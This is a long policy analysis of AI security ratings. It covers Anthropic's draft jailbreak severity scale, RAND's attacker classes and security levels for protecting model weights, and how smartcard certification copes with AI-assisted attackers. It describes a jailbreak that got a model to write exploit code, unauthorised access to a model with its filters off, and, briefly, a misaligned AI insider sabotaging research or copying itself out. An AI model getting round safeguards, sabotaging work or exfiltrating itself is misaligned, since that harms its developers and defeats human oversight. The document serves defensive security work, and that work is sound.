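A dispute in 2026 made jailbreak severity a political issue, and measuring the hours or dollars needed for a jailbreak would not have settled it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12 the US government, citing national security, barred non-US citizens from using it or Claude Mythos 5, its counterpart without safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and the model returned on July 1, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

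The cause was a cybersecurity jailbreak in which researchers at Amazon reportedly got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic regarded the case as borderline and close to routine defensive work. Resilient Cyber recounts that Anthropic's tests showed several less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, confirmed this result.

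The government and the company could both have been right about the facts. Someone had got past a safeguard on a very capable model, and what they obtained may have been available elsewhere. But the two sides had no agreed scale for recording both points, and so no common way to say whether the jailbreak justified withdrawing the model.

Bypasses are also hard to rate because Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a wide margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A person who gets past the classifier may therefore have obtained only help that falls within that margin, such as help finding a flaw that other models and tools can already find. Calling every bypass a "jailbreak" hides the difference between that help and a working cyberweapon.

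### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic outlined a scale when it announced the model's return, and published a fuller draft soon afterwards. It is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic describes the text as an early draft and has asked for criticism. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score or zero |
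|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Answers at the level of a specialist, or ones that greatly speed up a specialist's work, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond the tools attackers already have |
| Breadth | One technique that works for many targets or kinds of attack | A technique that works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with language models | The user needs a lot of skill and many attempts |
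| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The first and third axes both involve skill, but in different fields. Capability gain depends on whether the answers help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker has to know about handling language models. A jailbreak could therefore take great skill to use and still produce answers that help only a beginner.

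The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other qualities. Because the reviewer judges the gain against the tools available at the time, the same jailbreak can receive a lower level later.

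Reviewers may raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's examples of jailbreaks that could justify a higher level include those that reveal a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, those that the developer can't fix soon, and those that become much worse when combined with another unsolved problem.

Reviewers need to be able to adjust the level because very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 1 for discoverability and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first gives an attacker a serious capability for a single task, while the second gives a little help with several. Reviewers who consider the first more dangerous can raise its level.

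The rule offers limited protection because the four scores also depend on judgement. A reviewer who wants a low result can give a low score for capability gain instead of lowering the final level. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's own finding that weaker models could do the same work would probably have led to a very low score on that axis. The finding may well be correct, but it shows why it matters who does the scoring.

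### How the scale differs from attack potential

Both CJS and attack potential turn several separate judgements into one total, but they answer different questions:

| | Attack potential | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score means | A harder attack | A more serious jailbreak |
| Finding the attack | Identification phase | Discoverability |
| Repeating it | Exploitation phase | Ease of weaponization |
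| The attacker's gain | Not counted | Capability gain and breadth |
| Subject of the final rating | A product, through its easiest successful attack | One jailbreak |
| Changing the result | The developer may challenge it, and the certification body decides | Reviewers may raise it but not lower it |

If an attack becomes easier, its attack potential falls and its CJS total tends to rise, but only CJS includes the attacker's gain. A jailbreak that anyone can find in ten minutes would have a very low attack potential, but it would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale if it gave the attacker nothing new. One that took months to find could still be serious if it gave an ordinary criminal a specialist's abilities.

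Certifiers can leave the attacker's gain out of a bank card's rating because the level a developer claims for the card should already reflect what it protects. A general-purpose model has no single secret of known value. The attacker's gain depends on the request, the model and the other tools available, so Anthropic has to assess it for each jailbreak.

The two methods also treat secrecy differently. ENISA assumes that the finder shares the attack in full, whereas Anthropic gives zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. Anthropic's approach makes sense when a company is deciding how urgently to respond, but it assumes that nobody else has found the technique or soon will. If the technique leaks, its score rises even though neither it nor the model has changed.

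When smartcard developers challenge a score, they mostly push for one that makes their product look stronger, but Anthropic's rule allows only changes that make a jailbreak look more serious. Reviewers who apply that rule honestly will therefore overstate the danger more often than they understate it.

### Criticism of severity scores

Anthropic modelled CJS on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Some evidence suggests that older systems of this kind work badly for AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other systems to 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks.

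The study found that scores varied little from one attack to another, so the scoring systems gave little help in deciding which attacks were worst. Factors with a fixed set of possible values, such as those in CVSS, did especially badly. For example, one CVSS factor records whether the attacker works over a network or needs to be closer to the target. Almost anyone who attacks a chatbot works over a network, so that factor can't separate one attack from another. More general factors distinguished the attacks better.

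A weakness of the study is that language models did the scoring. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the scores of three models and reviewed the reasoning themselves. Averaging tends to reduce variation, so it may account for part of the result, and human specialists might have found more variety among the 56 attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also tested the method on nine software flaws with official ratings. The models matched the official CVSS values completely for seven flaws, but matched those of SSVC, one of the other systems, for only one. They attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original ratings.

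CJS avoids part of this problem because its axes are specific to jailbreaks and leave room for judgement. None of these studies tests CJS in a comparable way, so it is not yet known whether two reviewers would give the same jailbreak the same level. Anthropic's draft includes a few hypothetical and historical examples, which could be the start of a shared collection like the one smartcard laboratories use.

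Drawing on twenty years of experience with CVSS, Resilient Cyber objects instead that a jailbreak score could mislead people as CVSS scores have. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and moved to SSVC, which considers more of the circumstances. Circumstances also matter for jailbreaks, because the same technique is much more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

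Anthropic says it wants developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms. A common rating can help them do that even if it does not determine what each company should fix first. To decide that, companies would have to combine the rating with their own circumstances. Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a reasonable start but doubts that most companies would do this extra work, since most did not do it with CVSS.

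Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body control the scale, rather than the companies whose models are under review. It suggests OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for a wider range of AI weaknesses. The article's author discloses being a founding member of the AIVSS project.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) makes a similar case from the perspective of people who report jailbreaks. It says that developers grade reports by criteria outsiders often can't see, and that a finding one company treats as extremely serious may hardly interest another. Companies also have a reason to understate severity, because a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has experience of these disputes and stands to benefit from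 more outside testing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want developers to extend it beyond hacking to other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. They propose that an independent organisation eventually grade all reports by one standard. Until then, developers would publish their criteria and ideally let an outside expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in public statistics. This would give jailbreak ratings something like the certification body that settles disputes over smartcards.

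Google, by contrast, says reporting programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The disagreement also matters for scoring, because Anthropic treats the lack of a quick fix as one reason to raise a jailbreak's level. If Google is right, reviewers would have reason to raise the level of many jailbreaks.

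## Security levels and the attackers they assume

A thief who has a model's weights does not need a jailbreak and avoids the cost of training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND therefore set out how well a developer would have to protect its weights against different kinds of thieves.

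### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
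| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (insiders have access instead) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

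A class describes an operation rather than the group that runs it. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only the handful of operations they care about most count as OC5. Attacks by a skilled criminal group that picks targets at random count as OC2. A developer choosing a class to defend against therefore has to judge both what attackers could do and how badly they want its weights.

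Insiders are hard to place on the scale because someone like a disgruntled senior researcher may have little money or hacking skill but extensive access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, though some of the measures differ.

### From attackers to defences

Each security level should withstand the attacker class with the same number. RAND's wording is more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

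To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 types of attack, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then consulted experts on how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each type of attack against an average technology company. Scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20%, to 5, for a chance above 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3. As a starting point, RAND put the defences against each attack in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1, so defences against bribery start at SL3.

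That cut-off leaves some risk. If an attack has a 20% chance of success, five independent operations have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). However, RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so these figures are not probabilities of theft.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying harder. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a slow connection can make stealing them take a long time. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, during which someone might notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and caused legitimate users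 little inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. RAND (2024) concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

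### Starting from the attacker or from the attack

RAND starts from an attacker's resources and asks which defences would match them, whereas a certification laboratory estimates the effort behind an attack that worked on a particular product. Each AVA_VAN level also assumes an attacker, but a laboratory has to attack the product before anyone can certify it at that level. RAND calls for testing too, by an elite external team at SL3 and through attempts to take the weights at SL4. But its benchmarks are lists of measures, and a developer could adopt every measure for SL3 without demonstrating that a criminal syndicate would fail.

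Unlike a security level, an attack potential score can therefore show that a specific attack works, how much effort it takes and which factor makes it hard. But the score covers only the target of evaluation. It would not reveal that a data centre's suppliers are careless or that an employee is open to bribery, both of which RAND's levels address.

RAND also explains why the estimated cost of a single attack can be misleading. A way to break into a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. The smartcard method partly addresses this by rating discovery and repetition separately, but a state may have paid for much of the discovery years earlier.

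RAND measures labour in both people and time, while both certification tables count only time. An OC4 operation takes a year and an OC5 operation takes several years, but both would fall in the longest time band of either table. However, RAND combines skill, money, staff and access into one scale, while certifiers rate most of their factors separately.

RAND's feasibility scores are expert estimates of the chance of success, which attack potential leaves out, so they cannot substitute for it. RAND built its security levels without attack potential and does not suggest a way to convert between the two. The methods could still be used together. For SL5, RAND recommends developing devices that resemble hardware security modules but have an interface specialised for machine learning. ENISA's security-box rules already cover ordinary hardware security modules, so a laboratory might be able to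 rate attacks on such a device using attack potential, while the security level covered the staff, buildings and networks around it.

### What developers commit to

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and eleven of these covered protecting model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers generally promise to keep out more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous. Some of this protection has to start before release. OpenAI, for example, requires security controls while it is developing any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold.

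Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to RAND's scale by name. The July version separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its plans for itself. The following table covers three of its thresholds:

| What the model can do | Protection the industry should have against theft | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections |
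| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders, including the chief executive | Research unprecedented levels of security, and log and analyse all critical development work |

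SL4 appears only in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place.

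*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives as a further reason that RAND had called robust protection against state-level attackers "currently not possible". RAND said this about SL5, but not about SL4, which is also meant to stop most state operations.

Anthropic's choice of attacker also depends on politics, because it recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers not restrained by a credible safety regime. Organisations under such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats. RAND makes no such exception because it classes operations by their resources.

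### Attackers outside the promise

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and SL3 assume different attackers, despite the shared number. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's first release of a model under ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic set out to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it aimed to stop. In what it called a "minor revision" that same month, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

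Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also said that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to withstand insiders such as a senior member of the research team, so a developer that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3. AI assistance could also weaken Anthropic's second point, since an employee who has access but lacks technical skill might get that skill from a model.

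Most public evidence that Anthropic meets its standard comes from Anthropic itself. The company commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the protections work. Anthropic commits to a full outside review of a risk report if its oversight trust requests one, or if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. It also removes some details from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers (Anthropic, 2026).

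Smartcard certification also involves secrecy, but a certification body checks the confidential findings. RAND's levels have no equivalent body, and RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic, which apparently hadn't noticed the access itself, learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained Mythos Preview's exposure within 90 minutes. The case shows that people with limited permission got further than Anthropic intended, but not that the weights were poorly protected, since nobody took any.

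### Preparing for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, is trying to make SL5 achievable. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls in ten groups and builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The standard concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing, which developers have to plan years ahead. The task force aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and wants developers to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

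The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the taskforce has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach that level.

RAND's original SL5 concerned only the theft of weights. The new standard, according to its *Threat model*, also protects AI research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs, and it guards against tampering and disruption as well as theft. A developer could therefore meet RAND's 2024 benchmark and still fall short of the 2026 standard, which is only at version 0.1.

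RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to the research ideas behind better models. It uses the same five attacker classes but calls for different defences. A slow connection can delay someone copying terabytes of weights, but it does little to protect an idea that a researcher could reveal in a casual conversation. The top level therefore limits work on protected ideas to approved sites, restricts researchers' travel and may require them to live on site.

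### When one person can do the work of ten

RAND's classes depend partly on the number of people and weeks of work, and AI agents can reduce both. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's Zero Energy network stayed well within OC1's limits of several days and $1,000, which shows that a small budget can now buy a lot of skilled work. This does not mean that an amateur could break into an AI company, because the test left out human defenders and the model's safeguards.

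Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individual attackers. The evidence is a set of attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 that used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models, so if the report is right, attackers closed much of the gap without the company's most capable models. The evidence covers only operations that Anthropic detected, so it cannot show how common such attackers are. Nevo also expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable.

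RAND's definitions allow for some of this change. They describe operations "comparable to" those of a certain number of people, so one person whose AI-assisted attack matches the work of ten professionals over several months would count as OC3. More people could reach OC3 without its definition changing, but RAND's examples, such as hobbyists in OC1 and criminal syndicates in OC3, would be out of date.

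It is unclear whether the ten professionals in the OC3 definition also have AI. If they do, OC3 operations become more capable as AI improves, and the SL3 measures may need strengthening to stop them. If they don't, OC3 stays fixed, but a developer who only worried about lone hackers may now need SL3 instead of SL2.

RAND's attacker classes don't specify a baseline year. Some developers avoid this ambiguity by naming one in their capability thresholds. Anthropic suggests comparing the need for scarce weapons experts with what it would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023. METR reports that, for its biological and chemical threshold, OpenAI compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools.

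AI also helps attackers more with some tasks than with others. It can supply code and analysis, but not a state's legal cover, its access to communications networks or an agent already working inside the company. One person with AI might match an OC4 team at finding software flaws and still be no better than an OC1 attacker at getting into a building. A single scale cannot describe that person well. RAND acknowledges that its scale is a simplification and suggests that developers adapt it for attackers who do not fit.

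RAND's feasibility scores probably need updating too. RAND marked seven of the 38 attack types as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people) and all five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark finding and using previously unknown software flaws, which models have since become much better at. RAND scored that attack 1 for amateurs and 2 for OC2. If amateurs with AI now succeed more than one time in five, the defences against it would belong in SL1 instead of SL2 under RAND's rule.

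In the 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not adjust the classes for AI. They reproduce the 2024 definitions with the same numbers of people, lengths of time and budgets. Their experts did consider attacks through a developer's software suppliers feasible even for amateurs, whereas the 2024 report gave amateurs the lowest score for a similar attack. But they attribute the newer rating to how easily attackers can exploit open-source software, and their experts were rating the theft of ideas rather than weights.

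The SL5 standard keeps RAND's description of the strongest attacker and adds misaligned or compromised AI models as a form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. Adding this kind of attacker does not establish how many people an AI agent replaces.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same tools, and AI companies can use a new model to defend their own systems before outsiders have it. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems. People could not read that much material. If it works, this monitoring could help against some of the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes.

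In *AI security policy*, a working draft from July, ekr (2026) sees some progress in using AI to secure software but judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. The draft treats AI as very effective at both finding and exploiting flaws. A defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and install the fix on every affected system, while an attacker may need only one unpatched system.

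RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another, because each can offer a separate route to the weights. For example, an AI tool that removed every software flaw would not stop an employee from taking a bribe, though monitoring might reveal what the employee did next.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an internal AI assistant with broad access might show employees information they are not permitted to see. For research ideas that need protection from OC4 attackers, they would forbid AI coding assistants that do not run locally. A frontier developer could run its own model locally, but its smaller suppliers might have to work without a coding assistant.

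AI also does little to speed up the process of setting up some of the strongest defences. Isolated buildings, vetted staff and separate supply chains can take years to establish, while attackers can use a new model as soon as they get access to it.

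## Keeping a rating valid as attackers' tools improve

Within weeks, a new AI model can change the resources an attack requires, but a certificate may stay in force for years. Certifiers had this problem long before AI, because lasers, microscopes and analysis software also get better and cheaper. They stop giving points for attacks that have become routine, revise the equipment categories and the list of known attacks, and limit how long a certificate lasts.

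### How the smartcard table follows attackers

The certification body sets a cut-off date for a new kind of attack. After that date, ENISA no longer gives points for inventing the attack, but still counts the work of applying it to a particular chip.

Suppose an expert takes six weeks to invent a way of disturbing a chip and make it work on one product. That time adds 5 points to the identification phase. After the cut-off, only the time spent making the attack work on the product counts. If that takes two weeks, it adds 3 points. A chip that scored 31 now scores 29 and no longer reaches High, although neither the chip nor the attack has changed.

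The rule applies to one attack at a time, which suits a technique that spreads through papers and conferences until every competent laboratory knows it. But AI might make it easier to invent attacks in general, including ones nobody has published. Evaluators would then have to rely on ENISA's broader instruction to rate how hard an attack is for outsiders. ENISA also gives no criteria for choosing the cut-off date, so certification bodies have to judge when a technique has become common.

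For equipment, ENISA expects computing power to grow, tools to become cheaper and easier to get, and new tools to appear, so it plans to update its price table regularly. A price change can also alter a score without any update. If a machine's price fell from €210,000 to €190,000, it would normally move from bespoke to specialised, and an attack that relies on it would lose 2 points in each phase. Price is the main guide but not the only one. ENISA notes that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market, so an attacker may struggle to buy a machine that looks affordable.

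If it is unclear whether attack software is still beyond the state of the art, and therefore bespoke, the question may go to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), where national authorities meet. AI could make such questions more common, because an agent may now be able to write a program that only a few specialists could have written a year ago.

The catalogue of attack types is easier to keep current. People from chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies wrote it, and they present it as the state of the art at the time of writing. ENISA encourages laboratories to search for new attacks themselves, so a laboratory can try a new kind of attack before anyone revises the catalogue.

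Revising the binding document takes longer. ENISA dated the second version of the smartcard document February 2025, and the ECCG endorsed it on March 11. The European Commission adopted it on December 8, and it took effect on December 29, about ten months after the date on its cover. The revision made only small changes, clarifying who may see the most secret design information and adding a reference to another document.

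Eurosmart, the smartcard industry's association, asks for a more agile way to update such documents in its response, *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*. But the Commission warns that a change in the middle of an evaluation could disrupt the work and delay the certificate. According to ICCC's *Lessons Learned from Implementing EUCC and Managing an Evolving Environment* (2026), the people who run the scheme already work in a continuously changing environment because of regular updates.

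### Expiry, review and repair

The certification body decides how long each certificate lasts, taking the product's characteristics into account. The usual limit is five years, but the European Commission lets a national authority approve a longer period. Eurosmart (2022) points out that makers of identity documents have to renew the certificate several times, because the documents are usually valid for ten years, on top of the time spent developing and issuing them.

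In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Mariia Bakhtina, whose team at Masaryk University matches public vulnerabilities to certified products. The team found that about 6 in 10 of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. The figure excludes smartcards, which laboratories test harder than most products. It doesn't establish that attackers had improved, since a flaw may have gone unnoticed for years.

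A certification body can review a certificate early, either because the holder asks or for "other justified reasons". The Commission recognised in its December 2025 amendment that a change in the threat environment could require reassessment even if the product has not changed. An AI model that made a class of attacks much easier would seem to qualify, although the Commission gives no examples.

If the product passes reassessment, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The body can also suspend a certificate while the holder deals with a problem. A reassessment that begins after a new table takes effect uses that table. Until such a reassessment, the product keeps the rating it earned under the old one.

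Buyers cannot easily see how recent the last check was. Under the amendment, a certificate's identification number contains the year of the first certificate, even if a later review has led to a new certificate. Buyers who want to know whether a certificate is still valid have to look it up, for example through the QR code on the product's label.

The Commission cites fixing an exploitable vulnerability in a certified product as an example of a "major change", which requires a new evaluation. Until the laboratory finishes that evaluation, customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

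Certifiers ease this problem with procedures they call "assurance continuity". *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes them as a way to extend a certificate to an updated product without starting again. The EUCC rules reproduced by Lexaris also cover patches that a developer applies under a process the evaluators have already assessed.

### How certifiers rated machine learning

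Attackers already use machine learning against chips, and the smartcard document has a procedure for rating its use. In simpler power analysis, the attacker assumes in advance how the measurements relate to the data inside the chip. In a "profiled" attack, the attacker first learns this relationship from a training chip with known secrets.

The template attack, an older form of profiling, assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve and works poorly when they don't. Machine learning doesn't need this assumption because it learns directly from the raw measurements. ENISA warns that machine learning can defeat protections that withstand the simpler attacks. Against RSA, a widely used encryption method, a trained network may need only one recording from the target.

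ENISA's procedure concentrates on the training chip and has no separate factor for machine learning. If only the developer can supply a training chip, evaluators apply the double calculation for open samples.

Evaluators give the training chip fewer points if an attacker could use a sibling product (a related one already in use) instead. If that product is freely available but nobody has publicly recognised it as a substitute, they still give 2 points for the effort of discovering this. ENISA also requires a laboratory that reuses something it learned from special samples in a previous evaluation to carry over the points for those samples. Otherwise the new chip would look easier to attack than it is for an outsider.

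Certifiers adapted to machine-learning attacks by rating the scarce resource those attacks still needed, a chip to train on. This approach is harder to apply to AI agents because a chip developer can restrict the supply of training samples but can't control who gets a general-purpose agent. An agent can also read papers, write code and plan experiments without first training on the target, so it may reduce the time, expertise and inside knowledge an attack needs all at once. If an agent set up a machine-learning attack for someone who couldn't do it alone, the attack would need less expertise but would still need a chip to train on.

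### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component built into much software, Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic illustrates its draft scale for jailbreak severity with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell.

In two of Anthropic's three cases, this happens in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives the attacker something new, so it counts as more severe. In the third case, it happens today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak sits at the bottom of the scale. The model does essentially the same thing each time, but the rating differs because the baseline, the tools attackers already have, has improved.

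Once scanners can find a flaw, a product that still contains it is easier to attack, so its attack potential score falls, indicating a weaker product. A jailbreak that reveals the same flaw becomes less serious, because attackers can find the flaw without it. Better tools affect the two ratings differently because attack potential includes the help an attacker gets from common tools, while the severity scale subtracts that help.

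An undated statement that "AI adds nothing" to an attack is ambiguous. It could mean that the attack is still difficult with AI, or that AI help is now so common that a new model makes no further difference. A certifier would respond very differently to each. To tell which is meant, a reader needs the date of the rating and a description of the tools it assumed.

A baseline that keeps moving can hide gradual gains. If four successive models each make an attack slightly easier, reviewers may find no serious gain each time, even if the four together have brought the attack within a beginner's reach. Some developers avoid this in their capability thresholds by comparing new models with the tools of 2021 or 2023. But a fixed year becomes harder to test against over time, because people in a comparison group would have to work without tools they now use every day.

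A certificate has a date, and its supporting documents list the evaluation criteria and methods, but it is harder to tell which tools the evaluator assumed attackers would have. If one product reached AVA_VAN.5 in 2024 and another in 2026, their evaluators could have assumed that attackers would get different amounts of help from AI, and the level alone would not show the difference.

Organisations that assess their own risks have the same problem. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network.

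### What certifiers said in Rome

The programme for the International Common Criteria Conference, held in Rome from September 28 to October 1, 2026, listed fourteen sessions with AI or language models in their titles, including a keynote by Matt Fussa of Cisco on modernising Common Criteria. Most of these sessions seem to have dealt with AI inside products or AI as an aid to certification work, rather than with attackers who use AI.

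The exception most relevant to ratings was an hour-long panel on the last morning. The ICCC's description lists the calculation of attack potential among the parts of an evaluation that AI is reshaping. Tiziano Inzerilli, who coordinates Italy's certification body, led the discussion. The panellists were Naruki Kai, a project editor of ISO/IEC 25959; Mirko Malacario of ACN, the Italian cybersecurity agency; Yi Mao of the laboratory company atsec; and Dan O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm. The description doesn't include their views on how the calculation should change, and there seems to be no public record of their conclusions.

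Two other ACN officials, Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi, raised more specific concerns in an abstract published by ICCC. They say developers who use AI are creating products so complex that human evaluators struggle to analyse them with the resources of a normal evaluation. They also argue that patches protect users less than before because attackers can analyse them with AI. If both points are right, laboratories will miss more flaws before certification, and fixing them afterwards will be riskier. The abstract has no data on either point, and in it the officials promise to identify risks, not solutions.

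Malacario's abstract, published by ICCC, favours adapting certification over replacing it. Malacario, Cavarretta, Orazi and Inzerilli all work for ACN, so the most direct public comments reflect one agency's thinking more than a consensus among certifiers.

None of these abstracts proposes new point values. Neither GlobalPlatform nor the ISO/IEC 25959 project has yet told laboratories how many points to give a chip attack when the attacker uses an agent.

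### Giving evaluators AI

Laboratories could respond by using AI themselves. An evaluator with an AI agent could try more attacks in the same three months and might keep up with products that have become too complex to review by hand. Evaluators at TÜVIT, a German laboratory, have already tried AI tools. Marc Le Guin, who heads its evaluation body, was due to present successes and failures, according to ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026).

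The abstract treats reproducibility as the main constraint, since another evaluator has to be able to check a result. Checking is fairly easy when AI finds a working attack, because the evaluator can save the attack as a script that anyone can run without the AI that found it. It is harder when AI finds nothing, because that result may depend on the attacking model's version, its settings and chance. A later model might also find a flaw that this one missed.

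Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the site security rules effectively rule out cloud AI for the most secret design information. A laboratory could run a model on its own computers, and the Rome programme included a talk by Lee Yang Peng of DACTA on using local language models in certification work. The laboratory would then have to pay for the hardware and would probably depend on open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by some months. Attackers might have access to those closed models.

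The ICCC panel description lists two more risks, unreliable analysis and a loss of skill among evaluators. Loss of skill could directly affect attack ratings, which depend on experienced people recognising when an estimate is wrong. If agents take over routine analysis, new evaluators may gain less of this experience.

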